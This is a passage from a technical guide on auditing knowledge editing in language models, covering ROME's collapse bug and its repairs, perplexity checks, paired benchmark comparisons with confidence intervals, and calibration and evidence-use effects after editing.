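Yang and colleagues then applied four editors (constrained fine-tuning, MEND, ROME and MEMIT) to the three models, using both CounterFact and zsRE. They made each edit on a fresh copy, measured perplexity on the 50-sentence set, and counted any perplexity above 1,000 as a collapse. The search took about 43 days on one GPU, or roughly ten seconds per edit.

The models collapsed only when ROME edited facts from CounterFact. Of the 21,919 edits to each model, 77 (0.35%) caused collapse in GPT-2-XL, 85 (0.39%) in GPT-J and 21 (0.10%) in Llama-2-7b. The worst edit to GPT-2-XL raised its perplexity to about 180,000, more than three times that of a model that treats all tokens as equally likely. GPT-2-XL's accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 44.6% to zero.

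Earlier evaluations probably missed such rare failures because they reported averages. These failures matter much more when edits accumulate. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments with the original ROME code, an edit of this kind destroyed the model whenever it appeared in a sequence. At a rate of 0.35%, a random sequence of about 200 CounterFact edits has an even chance of containing at least one. A sequence of 5,000 edits on GPT-J would contain about 19.

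When an edit causes GPT-2-XL or GPT-J to collapse, its subject is nearly always a single common word at the start of the prompt, as in "France is a part of the" or "Xbox is a product of". In the Llama-2-7b cases, the subject usually ends in a full stop, as in "Joe Garagiola Sr." or "Bandai Co., Ltd."

### Hard and normal edits in sequence

The collapse cases for the three models overlap, and together they make up 107 different edits, which Yang and colleagues named HardCF. They ran these 107 edits in sequence with each editor, and then did the same with 107 randomly chosen CounterFact edits that had not caused collapse. These are the final perplexities for Llama-2-7b, which started at 37.3:

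| Editor | After 107 normal edits | After 107 hard edits |
|---|---|---|
| FT-L | 2,170 | 2,120 |
| MEND | 44,600 | 40,700 |
| ROME | 37.5 | 119 billion |
| MEMIT | 99.8 | 68,500 |

Models edited with FT-L or MEND collapsed on ordinary facts as well as hard ones. FT-L had the best CounterFact+ score of the three editors for single edits on GPT-J, so an editor that does well after one edit may still cause collapse after a hundred. Models edited with ROME or MEMIT collapsed only on the hard facts, usually in fewer than 60 edits. Results on Mistral-7b were similar.

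There were two exceptions on the hard set. MEMIT left GPT-2-XL with a perplexity of only 72.9, but just 23 of its 107 edits succeeded. FT-L raised GPT-J's perplexity from 50.3 to 268.6, which is below the threshold for collapse but more than five times the original.

HardCF is small, so Yang and colleagues built a second set, HardEdit. They gave GPT-3.5 examples of hard cases and a list of common one-word subjects, and asked it for similar false facts, such as "France is famous for the Pyramids". Of the 1,392 edits it produced, they kept the 469 that each raised GPT-2-XL's perplexity above 1,000 when applied alone with ROME. This 34% collapse rate is about a hundred times the rate in CounterFact, which confirms that short subjects at the start of a prompt are a cause of collapse. Applied one after another, the HardEdit edits badly damaged the model in nearly every combination of model and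 editor.

Both sets consist of edits that broke the original ROME code, so they mostly test for one fault. A corrected ROME ought to pass them, but passing is weak evidence that it avoids other kinds of damage. MEMIT's failure on HardCF is also unexplained, because the researchers who later traced ROME's single-edit collapses left collapse in sequential editing for future work.

### Why the ROME update exploded

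Yang and colleagues returned to the collapse cases later in 2024 and traced them to the key mismatch in the released ROME code. Call the key averaged over random prefixes k̄, and call the key from the bare prompt kᵤ. The code calculated:

W′ = W + (v∗ − Wkᵤ)(C⁻¹k̄)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k̄)ᵀkᵤ)

The intended formula has k̄ in every position. The mistake leads to collapse as follows.

1. For most subjects, kᵤ and k̄ are similar. The denominator is then close to its intended value, and the mistake does little harm.
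2. In a GPT model, each token receives information only from the tokens before it. The first token has none before it, and in GPT-2-XL and GPT-J its key is very different from the keys of later tokens.
3. If the subject is the first token of the prompt, kᵤ is one of these unusual keys. The average k̄ is an ordinary key, because the prefixes move the subject to a later position.
4. C⁻¹k̄ and kᵤ then have almost nothing in common, so their product, the denominator, is close to zero.
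5. The code divides by this tiny number, and the weight change becomes enormous.

Yang and colleagues measured both the numerator and the denominator of the fraction. The last column below divides the average numerator by the average denominator to roughly estimate the size of a typical update.

| Model | Cases | Numerator | Denominator | Approximate update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | normal | 79.91 | 9.60 | 8.3 |
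| GPT-2-XL | collapse | 168.55 | 0.04 | 4,200 |
| GPT-J | normal | 88.69 | 12.78 | 6.9 |
| GPT-J | collapse | 140.27 | 0.04 | 3,500 |
| Llama-2-7b | normal | 16.52 | 2.63 | 6.3 |
| Llama-2-7b | collapse | 4.57 | 0.01 | 460 |

On GPT-2-XL the update is about 500 times too large. The numerator accounts for a factor of 2 and the denominator for a factor of 240.

The edit still appears to work because the tiny denominator cancels out for the bare prompt, so the model gives the new answer. For any other key, the layer adds the same change times a multiplier, which the tiny denominator inflates. For example, an unrelated token's key might have a harmless multiplier of 0.05 when the denominator is 9.60. If the denominator shrinks to 0.04, the multiplier becomes 12. The layer then adds twelve times the full change to that token, and similar errors occur throughout the text.

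Several tests support this account. When Yang and colleagues put random text before the prompts of the collapse cases, the subjects' keys became normal. The first tokens of ordinary prompts have the same unusual keys, so editing does not create them. At the layer that ROME edits in GPT-2-XL, the keys of first tokens lie close together, at an average distance of 0.6 from their centre, compared with 13.9 for later tokens.

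Llama-2-7b, Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b avoid the first-token problem because their tokenisers insert a special marker at the start of every input, so the subject comes second. Removing the marker made these models collapse too. It is less certain why first tokens have such unusual keys. The lack of earlier tokens probably matters, since the first token looks normal in the encoder of T5-3B, where information flows in both directions. Position also plays some part. Giving the first token the position code of the second lowered the average perplexity of collapsed GPT-2-XL models from about 19,900 to 1,400, but it didn't reverse the collapse in GPT-J.

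Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) replicated this result with three new edits to GPT-2-XL in *KnowledgeDebugger*, a visual tool for trying out editors. An edit that placed China in Antarctica, with "China" as the first word of the prompt, multiplied perplexity by 50. An edit to "Sri Lanka", which also came first but has more than one token, was harmless, as was an edit to "Germany" in the middle of a prompt.

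### The repaired versions of ROME

Gupta and colleagues' repair, r-ROME, uses the averaged key k̄ everywhere. It shrank the largest updates by orders of magnitude and removed the sudden collapses. For 5,000 single edits on GPT-J, it also raised paraphrase success from 96.3% to 99.1% and the Neighbourhood Score from 75.8% to 80.6%. They also tested p-ROME, which uses the bare key everywhere. It stopped the collapses too, but its paraphrase success was lower than r-ROME's, at 97.0%.

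The repair, r-ROME, prevents sudden collapse but not gradual decline over many edits. After the same 5,000 edits in sequence, its Neighbourhood Score was 59.5%, about 21 points lower than for single edits.

Yang and colleagues made the same correction independently and named it C-ROME. They tested it on the edits that had caused collapse. The highest perplexity after any of these edits fell from 26,085 to 70.7 on GPT-2-XL, from 25,909 to 51.8 on GPT-J and from 10,575 to 33.2 on Llama-2-7b, all close to the unedited values. But most of the edits no longer worked:

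| Model | Edit success, bare prompt | Edit success, prefix added | Paraphrase success, prefix added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 5.2% | 100% | 16.9% |
| GPT-J | 30.6% | 100% | 32.9% |
| Llama-2-7b | 18.7% | 91.3% | 29.4% |

C-ROME ties the new value to the key k̄, but a prompt that begins with the subject produces the key kᵤ. The two keys are so different that the model doesn't retrieve the new value. Adding one of the random prefixes to the start of the prompt at test time moves the key closer to k̄, and nearly all the edits then succeed, although performance on paraphrases remains weak.

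This failure would barely affect an overall success rate, because the affected edits make up less than 0.4% of CounterFact. An auditor who uses a repaired ROME on an older GPT model should therefore test one-word subjects separately, both at the start of a prompt and in the middle of a sentence. On newer models, the start marker usually removes the problem.

The 21 Llama-2 cases are only partly explained. ROME reads the key at the subject's last token, which is a full stop in these cases, and the key again changes sharply when a prefix comes before the subject. C-ROME prevents the collapse, so this mismatch is clearly involved, but Yang and colleagues did not investigate why a full stop has this effect. The same edits are harmless on GPT-2-XL, GPT-J, Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b.

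The faulty version of ROME is still in use. Benz and colleagues ran their 2026 tests with the EasyEdit library, which offers both the original ROME and r-ROME. Only the original collapsed on the China edit. Anyone who reports damage from ROME should say which version caused it. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026), a study of how to reverse edits, found that ROME edits raised GPT-2-XL's mean perplexity from 17.8 to 44.5. The most extreme values were in the tens of millions. The mismatched keys would produce spikes like these.

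### Running a perplexity check

The auditor should choose the test texts before editing and keep them fixed. ME-PPL is a reasonable start, but it contains only short English sentences. If people use the model for programming, conversation or other languages, the auditor should add samples of each and report their results separately. The auditor should also leave out any text that states the fact being edited. A model edited to place the Louvre in Rome ought to be worse at predicting "the Louvre in Paris", and the test would wrongly count that as damage.

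Comparing perplexity before and after an edit requires running both models on the same tokens, including any start marker. A perplexity value means little by itself because it depends on the text. For example, Llama-2-7b's perplexity of 37.3 on isolated sentences cannot be compared with a result on long Wikipedia articles. The ratio of the edited model's perplexity to the original's is more informative.

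Fifty sentences are enough to catch a collapse after a single edit, and a thousand give a steadier figure for any edit that looks suspicious. As with locality, the auditor should report the worst results as well as the average. In sequential editing, measuring after every edit or small batch shows when the damage began, and a copy of the model saved just before that point lets the auditor undo the edit.

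Some papers report a different quantity under a similar name: they let the model write and then use another model to calculate the perplexity of its output. This can give bad text a good score, because repetition is easy to predict. *Open CDLM* (2026), a benchmark for a different type of language model, mixed 205 repetitive texts, which had a perplexity of 4.1, with 307 texts stitched together from unrelated passages, which had a perplexity of 22.2. The two opposite faults cancelled out, so the mixture scored 11.3, which was 25% better than the normal texts it was compared with, and its average word entropy was within 0.2% of theirs. A check for collapse should use human text, and any score on the model's own output needs to be calculated for each text separately.

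The last step is to read some of the generated text. A few continuations are usually enough, if some begin with the edited subject, some mention it halfway through, and some are on unrelated topics. Sampling settings affect repetition, so they should match the ones users will have. Rosati and colleagues got much worse ratings when they always used the model's most likely next word.

### Interpreting a moderate rise

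Yang and colleagues intended perplexity to detect drastic changes. Their threshold of 1,000 suits that purpose but is far too lenient as a standard for a usable model. After 107 normal MEMIT edits, Llama-2-7b's perplexity had risen from 37.3 to 99.8, still only a tenth of the threshold. This means the geometric mean probability it gave to correct tokens had fallen by 63%. The model's score on PIQA dropped moderately, from 78.5% to 70.7%, but its score on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge that isn't multiple choice, dropped from 18.6% to 1.2%. A rise in perplexity of this size is a reason to run full benchmarks, because perplexity alone doesn't show which abilities the model has lost.

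Smaller rises in perplexity are harder to interpret. *FisherEdit* (2026), which presents an editor that tries to protect the weights most important to existing abilities, reports perplexity on Wikipedia text after 200 to 1,000 sequential edits. Perplexity rose from 10.8 to 11.1 with the new editor, and by more with AlphaEdit. Scores on tests of programming and advanced science also fell with AlphaEdit, which is consistent with its larger rise in perplexity, but the size of the loss on those tests can't be inferred from either rise.

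Perplexity can also stay almost unchanged when an edit seriously damages a model's performance on a narrow subject. If an edit makes perplexity ten times higher on texts about French museums, and these texts supply 1% of the tokens in the test set, the overall perplexity is multiplied by 10 to the power of 0.01, or 1.023. GPT-2-XL's perplexity would rise from 68.4 to 70.0, a change most people would ignore.

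## Comparing general benchmark scores before and after editing

An auditor can find out which abilities an edit has damaged by giving the original and edited models the same benchmark questions in arithmetic, reading, reasoning and other skills, then comparing the scores. But studies have reached opposite conclusions about the same editing method on the same model, and some used tests too small to detect a moderate loss.

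### Setting up the comparison

The questions, prompt wording, any worked examples, software, numerical precision and decoding settings should be the same in both runs, so that only the weights differ. Running the unedited model twice can show whether its answers change without an edit, as can happen when a GPU adds numbers in a different order. If they do, the effect of an edit has to be larger than that noise.

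The tests should cover different skills, and the unedited model should score above chance on each one so that damage can lower its score. GPT-2-XL scores about 21% on MMLU, which is no better than guessing among the four options for each question. An edit could erase everything the model knows about the subjects tested without lowering that score.

The scoring method also affects the result. On four-option multiple-choice questions, a model that produces gibberish scores 0% if it has to write its answer, but about 25% if the software picks the option to which the model assigns the highest probability. An auditor should use one method throughout and count the outputs that contain no readable answer, because a model that can no longer follow the answer format may still have the knowledge.

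Single edits, batches and sequences need separate results. A full benchmark run is too slow to repeat for thousands of single edits. In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), running MMLU on Llama-2-7B took 103 minutes with fast inference software and 840 minutes without it. Some memory-based editors add components that this software does not support, so models edited with them must be tested without it. A practical compromise is to run the benchmarks after a random sample of single edits, and after the edits that raised perplexity most. A batch test should use the batch size planned for real use. The auditor should test a sequence at several points, because scores can hold steady for a while and then fall to zero within a few dozen edits.

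### How large a drop a test can detect

Because both models answer the same questions, the auditor can count the questions whose result changed. Let n be the number of questions, b the number that only the original model got right, and c the number that only the edited model got right. Then:

drop = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The 95% confidence interval is the drop plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

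This example uses invented results on GSM8K, a test of 1,319 school mathematics problems. The original model solves 680. The edited model fails 80 of those but solves 52 that the original failed, so it solves 652 in total. The drop is 28/1,319, or 2.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.87 points and a 95% interval from 0.4 to 3.8 points. If the auditor had kept only the two totals and treated them as separate samples, the interval would run from −1.7 to 5.9 points and include zero. Saving the result for every question is worth the small effort because it allows the auditor to calculate the narrower interval.

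The same reasoning helps in choosing a test. The smallest drop that a test will detect 80% of the time is roughly 2.8 × √(f/n), where n is the number of questions and f is the share whose result changes in either direction. The table assumes that f is 10% and uses the test sizes that Li and colleagues list. The last column shows the smallest drop the auditor could detect from the two totals alone, for a model that gets about half the questions right.

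| Test | Questions | Detectable drop, question by question | Detectable drop, totals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sample of 100 questions | 100 | 8.9 points | 20 points |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1,221 | 2.5 | 5.7 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 2.4 | 5.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied hard tasks) | 6,511 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| MMLU | 14,079 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

Detecting a one-point drop takes about 7,800 questions. If 20% of results change instead of 10%, every figure in the third column rises by 41%.

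An unchanged score also needs a confidence interval. If the edited model fails 66 GSM8K problems that the original solved and solves 66 that the original failed, the interval for the change in score still extends 1.7 points on either side of zero. The auditor can therefore rule out a large loss but not a loss of one point.

Running many tests raises the risk of a false alarm. With eight independent tests at the 95% level, the chance that at least one shows a difference by luck is about one in three. Widening the intervals from ±1.96 to ±2.73 standard errors lowers that chance to about 5%. These intervals account only for uncertainty from the choice of questions. A different set of edits might do more or less harm, so a claim about an editor in general requires testing several sets of edits.

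### Eight tasks on three older models

Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, ran one of the first broad comparisons of this kind. They edited GPT-2-XL, Llama-1-7B and Llama-2-7B with randomly chosen zsRE facts. Their editors were ROME, MEMIT, MEND and KN (knowledge neurons), which looks for individual units in the feed-forward layers that seem to express a fact and changes the weights of those units. The edited models then attempted eight kinds of task with no worked examples in the prompt:

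- school mathematics problems (GSM8K)
- deciding whether one sentence follows from another (RTE)
- factual questions (Natural Questions)
- yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ)
- choosing the next line of a dialogue (MuTual)
- summarising a conversation (SAMSum)
- finding names of people, places and organisations in a text (CoNLL03)
- judging whether a text is positive or negative (SST-2)

Gu and colleagues tested ROME and KN in sequential editing, where scores fluctuated but tended to fall as edits accumulated. A single KN edit reduced Llama-1-7B's scores to close to zero on every task, although it changed fewer than 1% of the model's parameters. They tested MEND and MEMIT in batch editing, where scores usually fell as the batch grew. Scores declined similarly when they edited in a sequence of batches.

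The general trend is convincing because it holds across three models and most tasks, but individual results need more caution. GPT-2-XL solves only about 1% of GSM8K problems before editing, so its score can barely fall. The study by Gu and colleagues also first appeared before the discovery of the bug in the ROME code, and the bug may account for some of ROME's decline. Its most severe effect, collapse after one edit, is a less likely explanation, because Yang and colleagues saw it only with CounterFact facts and Gu and colleagues used zsRE.

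### RECT

Gu and colleagues attributed the damage to overly large changes in the weights. For each weight W in the edited matrix, they measured the relative change δ = |ΔW/W|, where ΔW is the amount the edit adds. After one ROME edit to GPT-2-XL, 20% of the weights had changed by more than 7.7% of their original value, and 10% had changed by more than 17.1%. After 15 sequential edits, those shares had grown to 73% and 52%.

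Their repair, called RECT (relative change in weight), is a filter applied to the weight change before adding it to the model:

1. The editor calculates ΔW in the usual way.
2. RECT ranks the entries of ΔW by δ.
3. It keeps the top k% unchanged and sets the rest to zero.

Because δ measures each change relative to the original weight, RECT favours changes to small weights. Suppose an edit adds 0.02 to a weight of 0.1 and 0.001 to a weight of 0.001. The values of δ are 0.2 and 1, so RECT would keep the second change before the first, even though the first is 20 times as large.

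With k = 40, RECT kept more than 94% of edit success and paraphrase success, and locality improved. RECT did better on these measures than keeping a random 40% of the changes or compressing them with principal component analysis. With k = 20, edits began to fail. Some loss is expected with ROME, because the subject's key no longer maps exactly to the new value once part of ΔW is missing.

On GPT-2-XL, general abilities held up better as RECT removed more of the weight change. The benefit appeared in most tasks, including summarisation and question answering, but sentiment analysis remained a problem. Gu and colleagues left longer sequences for future work. They explained the damage as overfitting to the edited facts, but their results more directly support the simpler claim that smaller weight changes do less harm.

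### How many edits each editor tolerated

Li and colleagues tested longer sequences, making CounterFact edits one at a time and measuring scores along the way. Their editors included PMET, a variant of MEMIT that takes attention outputs into account when it calculates the new value but still changes only the feed-forward weights. These are MMLU scores for Llama-2-7B, which scored 45.9% before editing:

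| Editor | 10 edits | 50 edits | 100 edits | 500 edits | 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KN | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ROME | 45.7% | 27.0% | 0.1% | – | – |
| MEMIT | 45.7% | 45.7% | 44.3% | 0% | 0% |
| PMET | 45.9% | 45.9% | 45.9% | 45.6% | 45.7% |
| MEND | 45.7% | 45.9% | 45.8% | 45.8% | 45.7% |

The models had to write out their answers, so a score of zero means they no longer produced readable ones. After 10,000 edits with ROME, MEMIT or PMET, models returned empty text or random characters regardless of the question.

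These limits did not carry over to other models. Llama-2-7B tolerated 1,000 PMET edits, but Mistral-7B scored zero on all four main benchmarks after 20, and GPT-2-XL did after 50. With MEMIT, GPT-2-XL held up better than Llama-2-7B. It still gave readable answers after 1,000 edits, while Llama-2-7B had stopped doing so by 500. A claim about how many edits an editor can handle therefore needs to name the model.

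Li and colleagues concluded that editing affects different abilities roughly equally, but their own scores include an important exception. After 100 MEMIT edits, Llama-2-7B lost only 1.6 of its 45.9 points on MMLU, while its GSM8K score fell by almost a third, from 14.4% to 9.9%. Testing on MMLU alone would have missed most of the damage. The GSM8K drop is a net loss of 60 problems. The published totals don't include how many individual results changed, but the confidence interval is widest if the edited model failed all 190 problems the original had solved and solved 130 others. Even then, the interval is 1.9 to 7.2 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

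Editing can make a model answer individual questions wrongly even when its overall benchmark score does not fall. In one example, the unedited Llama-2-7B correctly calculated that a program had 366 downloads over three months. Its answer changed to 306 after 50 MEMIT edits and to 126 after 100. Yet its overall GSM8K score after 50 edits was 15.1%, slightly higher than before editing.

Small rises deserve the same scepticism as small drops. After 1,000 MEND edits, the GSM8K score rose from 14.4% to 16.0%, but that gain is within the margin of error if about 10% of results changed.

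### Model size and instruction tuning

Li and colleagues also concluded that larger models suffer less from editing. They based this on six models from the Pythia family, which share a design but range from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. The MMLU scores after ten ROME edits do not rise steadily with size:

| Parameters | Before editing | After 10 ROME edits |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 24.4% | 0% |
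| 410 million | 26.1% | 0% |
| 1 billion | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| 2.8 billion | 28.0% | 22.7% |
| 6.9 billion | 25.7% | 1.9% |
| 12 billion | 26.2% | 2.6% |

The 1-billion-parameter model did best, and the two largest scored close to zero. All six models scored near chance before editing, so the test could show whether they still gave readable answers but not whether they had lost knowledge. With MEMIT, scores at every model size stayed near their original levels up to 100 edits. However, the published MEMIT scores for the 2.8-billion and 6.9-billion models are identical to the last digit, which suggests a copying error.

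The evidence on instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, is also mixed. Li and colleagues reported that tuned models decline more slowly than base models. After 100 MEMIT edits to Llama-2, for example, the chat version's GSM8K score fell from 20.3% to 18.5%, a much smaller loss than the base model's. But after 100 MEMIT edits to Mistral-7B, the instruction-tuned version scored zero on all four benchmarks, while the base version still scored 24.6% on MMLU.

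The Llama-2 results for ROME and PMET are doubtful because the edited chat model's scores are nearly identical to the edited base model's. The unedited chat model solved 20.3% of GSM8K problems, but after one ROME edit it solved 15.3%, the same as the base model after one edit. The team may have tested the base model twice.

The results for GRACE also need checking. GRACE leaves the original weights intact, yet Llama-2-7B's reported scores fell to zero after 100 edits. This could happen if GRACE applied its stored edits to benchmark questions. But after 50 edits, the scores with GRACE on the four benchmarks are exactly 3, 0, 2 and 7 points below those with ROME, and separate measurements would rarely all differ by whole numbers. An auditor should repeat the test before rejecting GRACE because of these figures.

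### Results from 2026

Suresh and Hariharan's tests of AlphaEdit showed that newer editors can tolerate longer sequences of edits than ROME did, so the limits Li and colleagues measured do not necessarily apply to fact editing in general.

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, instead of writing from left to right. They adapted MEMIT to two such models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, and tested them on the same questions before and after editing. The questions came from MMLU and from tests of sentiment, grammar, paraphrase detection, and two forms of inference between sentences.

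For edits whose new answers were two to four tokens long, LLaDA's average benchmark score stayed within 0.5 points of the original 76.3%, and Dream's rose by up to 1.8 points from 70.5%. After a larger batch of 2,000 CounterFact edits, the averages were 76.8% for LLaDA and 72.0% for Dream.

However, many of the longer edits had failed, and only 27% of those with four-token answers worked on LLaDA. The method had calculated the new value for a fully blank answer, but the model had to continue from a partly filled one. Park and Jo corrected this by including partly filled answers in the calculation, which raised success to 73%. LLaDA's benchmark average after the corrected edits was 76.3%, the same as before editing, so the failed edits do not explain its stability. For Dream, the corrected method lowered the average to 68.0% after 500 CounterFact edits, but the average was back at 70.8% after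 2,000.

The published scores are all whole percentages, and the averages match them exactly, which suggests that each task had about 100 questions. If so, the six tasks together had about 600. If 10% of results changed, the interval around a change in the average would be about 2.5 points on each side. On that estimate, Dream's rise of 1.8 points is not evidence of improvement, and its fall of 2.5 points is borderline. The results make severe damage unlikely but do not rule out a loss of a point or two.

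In *FABLE*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared their editor of the same name with two earlier ones, UnKE and AnyEdit, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. All three are free-text editors, which teach the model a whole passage in each edit instead of one triple. FABLE first writes the individual facts into layers 4 to 6, then adjusts layer 7 so that the model can reproduce the full passage. During each edit, it also tries to preserve the model's internal states on 20 samples of unrelated instructions.

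After each single edit, the model answered 25 questions, five from each of five tasks. AnyEdit clearly lowered scores on several tasks. UnKE preserved Llama-3's abilities about as well as FABLE did, but noticeably lowered Qwen2.5's scores. All three methods lowered Qwen2.5's scores, but FABLE lowered them the least.

With five questions per task, one changed answer moves an edit's score on that task by 20 points. The design can therefore estimate average damage over many edits, but it can't show whether a particular edit is safe. An interval for the average should treat each edit as one observation, since the 25 answers come from the same edited model and may fail together. Wang and colleagues did not test batches or sequences of edits, so their results don't measure accumulated damage.

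### Why studies disagree

Two of the studies already described rank ROME and MEND in opposite order on Llama-2-7B. In Li and colleagues' experiments, 100 ROME edits destroyed the model, while 1,000 MEND edits left its scores unchanged. In Yang and colleagues' perplexity tests, 107 ordinary ROME edits barely harmed the same model, but 107 MEND edits made it collapse. Both groups edited CounterFact facts in sequence.

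Differences in software or settings are a more plausible explanation for the ROME result than Yang and colleagues' exclusion of edits known to cause collapse. Such edits are so rare for this model that a random sequence of 100 has only a 9% chance of containing one. For MEND, the edits in one of the studies may not have accumulated as intended. An auditor can check for this by testing, after the last edit, whether the earliest edits still work.

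Batch size can matter more than the total number of edits. When Li and colleagues made 500 MEMIT edits to Llama-2-7B one at a time, its benchmark scores fell to zero, but Park and Jo made 2,000 edits in one batch and found no clear loss. The two studies used different models, so batch size is probably not the whole explanation. Gu and colleagues did find losses when they edited older models in large batches.

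Settings can also change the result for a single editor. In Kwon and colleagues' experiment, the damage from MEMIT depended on which text it protected. Park and Jo tried several strengths of constrained fine-tuning on LLaDA and reported the best one, which left the benchmark average at 76.2% after 500 edits. Li and colleagues used the EasyEdit library's default settings. Comparing a carefully tuned editor with a default one partly measures tuning effort.

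The choice of tasks affects which losses show up. Park and Jo, like Wang and colleagues, mostly used multiple-choice questions. Solving a GSM8K problem takes several steps, and an error at any of them can spoil the answer. This may be why arithmetic scores fell so much further than MMLU scores after 100 MEMIT edits. A set of short classification tasks could miss such damage entirely.

An average can hide changes on individual tasks, even when the benchmark includes the right ones. After one set of corrected edits with three-token answers, Dream's average rose from 70.5% to 71.5%. Its grammar score rose from 71% to 78%, while one of its inference scores fell from 69% to 62%. With about 100 questions per task, either change could be partly chance, but the drop in inference would justify a larger test, which the average alone would not have prompted.

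## Checking confidence and use of evidence when accuracy has not moved

Editing can make a language model less useful without lowering its benchmark score, because it can make the model's probabilities less reliable and worsen its use of documents in the prompt. For example, a help desk might send the model's answer to the customer if its probability is above 80%, and otherwise pass the question to a person. This works only if the probabilities roughly match how often the model is right, and if correct answers usually get higher probabilities than wrong ones. Many systems also put retrieved documents in the prompt. When a document contradicts what is stored in the model's weights, its answer may follow either one.

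### Underconfidence about edited facts

Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models*, tested ROME, MEND and in-context editing (IKE) on ten models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They subtracted each model's accuracy from the average probability it gave its answers, so a negative result means underconfidence. After ROME edits, Llama-3.2-3B answered 67.3% of paraphrased prompts correctly but gave its answers an average probability of 51.6%, so it was underconfident by 15.7 points. Before editing, it answered 12.5% correctly and was underconfident by 3.1 points. ROME and IKE shifted most of the models toward underconfidence, while MEND, whose edits often failed, had no consistent effect.

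Higher accuracy may explain part of the shift, because a model that is right 12.5% of the time can be underconfident by at most 12.5 points, while a more accurate model can be underconfident by more. Hasegawa and colleagues suggest another cause, though they did not test it. An edit succeeds as soon as the new answer is more likely than the others, so the editing method does not need to raise its probability further. Models trained on human feedback tend to be overconfident, and this partly offset the shift. After ROME edits, Llama-2-7B was underconfident by 10.4 points, but its chat version was overconfident by 3.0.

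These results concern the edited facts, so they show a weakness in the edits, not damage elsewhere. The help desk could compensate for uniform underconfidence by lowering its threshold, but no threshold works well if wrong answers get higher probabilities than correct ones.

### The risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve shows how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. To draw the curve, we rank the answers from most to least confident and recalculate the risk as we add each one. The area under the curve, or AURC, is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better.

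In this invented example, a model answers five questions and gets the same one wrong before and after editing. Its confidence in the wrong answer goes from the lowest of the five to the highest.

| Coverage | Risk before editing | Risk after editing |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 100% |
| 40% | 0% | 50% |
| 60% | 0% | 33.3% |
| 80% | 0% | 25% |
| 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Average (AURC) | 0.04 | 0.457 |

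Accuracy on the five questions is 80% both before and after editing. If the system declines the questions it is least confident about first, it could avoid its only error before editing by declining one question, but after editing it would have to decline all five.

AURC depends on accuracy as well as ranking, so it usually rises when a model makes more errors, even if the ranking is no worse. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) criticise AURC for giving too much weight to errors near the top of the ranking. In the example, moving the wrong answer from fifth place to fourth adds 0.05 to the AURC, while moving it from second to first adds 0.20. A model can therefore get a better AURC than one that is more accurate and ranks its answers better. Traub and colleagues propose dividing the errors by the total number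 of questions instead of the number answered, so that each step up the ranking adds the same amount, 0.04 in the example. An auditor can easily report both versions.

### Measuring the choice between memory and a document

*ClashEval* (2024) examined how a model's confidence in its first answer affects whether it keeps that answer or adopts the one in a contradictory document. Editing research has mostly tested whether an edited fact persists when context is added, and *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* found that it often does not. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, asked instead whether editing changes how a model uses documents about unedited facts.

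Suppose the model remembers that a company has its headquarters in Oslo, and a passage in the prompt places them in Madrid. For a question q and a passage c, Anand calculated

M(q, c) = log P(Madrid | q, c) − log P(Oslo | q, c)

If the model gives Madrid a probability of 0.02 and Oslo 0.60, M is about −3.4, so it keeps to its memory. The sign of M shows which answer the model prefers, and its distance from zero shows how strongly. Each fact came with four kinds of passage:

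- one that agrees with the model's memory (Oslo)
- one that presents the alternative as a genuine update (the company has moved to Madrid)
- one that states the alternative as a plain but false claim
- one that backs the false claim with an unsupported appeal to authority.

The model should follow the update and reject the false claims. These three passages name the same city, so the model can distinguish the update from the false claims only by their wording.

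Anand made 1,000 sequential CounterFact edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and then tested the model on 174 facts about other subjects. The unedited model had answered all of them correctly and confidently in three prompt formats. The editors were MEMIT, AlphaEdit and two versions of LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices. The "gentle" LoRA used settings chosen for edit success and locality.

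| Change to the model | MMLU | Perplexity | Rise in AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.75% | 9.80 | 0 |
| Random noise of matched size | 62.50% | 9.90 | 0.005 |
| Gentle LoRA | 62.75% | 28.96 | 0.107 |
| MEMIT | 60.50% | 11.49 | 0.102 |
| Aggressive LoRA | 61.00% | 39.23 | 0.124 |
| AlphaEdit | 27.50% | 30.70 | 0.164 |

Gentle LoRA left the MMLU score unchanged but raised the AURC about twenty times as much as the noise did. It shifted the typical preference towards memory, while MEMIT shifted it towards the passage. With both methods, preferences also became more alike across facts. When the passage made a plain false claim, the standard deviation of the log-odds fell by 36% with gentle LoRA and by 38% with MEMIT. An average would hide much of this, because shifts towards the passage on some facts cancel shifts towards memory on others.

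Anand also reports, without naming the editor, that the error rate in the most confident quarter of decisions rose from 21.7% to 34.2%. The error rate over all decisions rose by roughly a third as much. So accuracy was unchanged only on MMLU. The edited model made more wrong choices between memory and passage, and a change in ranking therefore does not fully explain the rise in AURC.

### What the controls rule out

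Repeating the whole evaluation without any edits reproduced the original results exactly, so the measuring procedure did not create the effect. Matched noise, meaning random changes to the same layers with the same update norm in each layer, did almost no harm, so the size of the weight change alone can't explain the result.

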